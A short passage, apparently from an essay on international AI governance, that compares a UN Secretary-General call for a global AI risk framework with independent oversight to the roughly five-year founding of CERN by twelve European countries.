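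According to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Of the three, this is the closest to the CERN path in reach, although it is a plan to supervise AI rather than build it together. A year would be very fast. CERN took almost five years from the first public proposal, in December 1949, to its founding, and it involved only twelve European countries, none of which had to give up a weapon.
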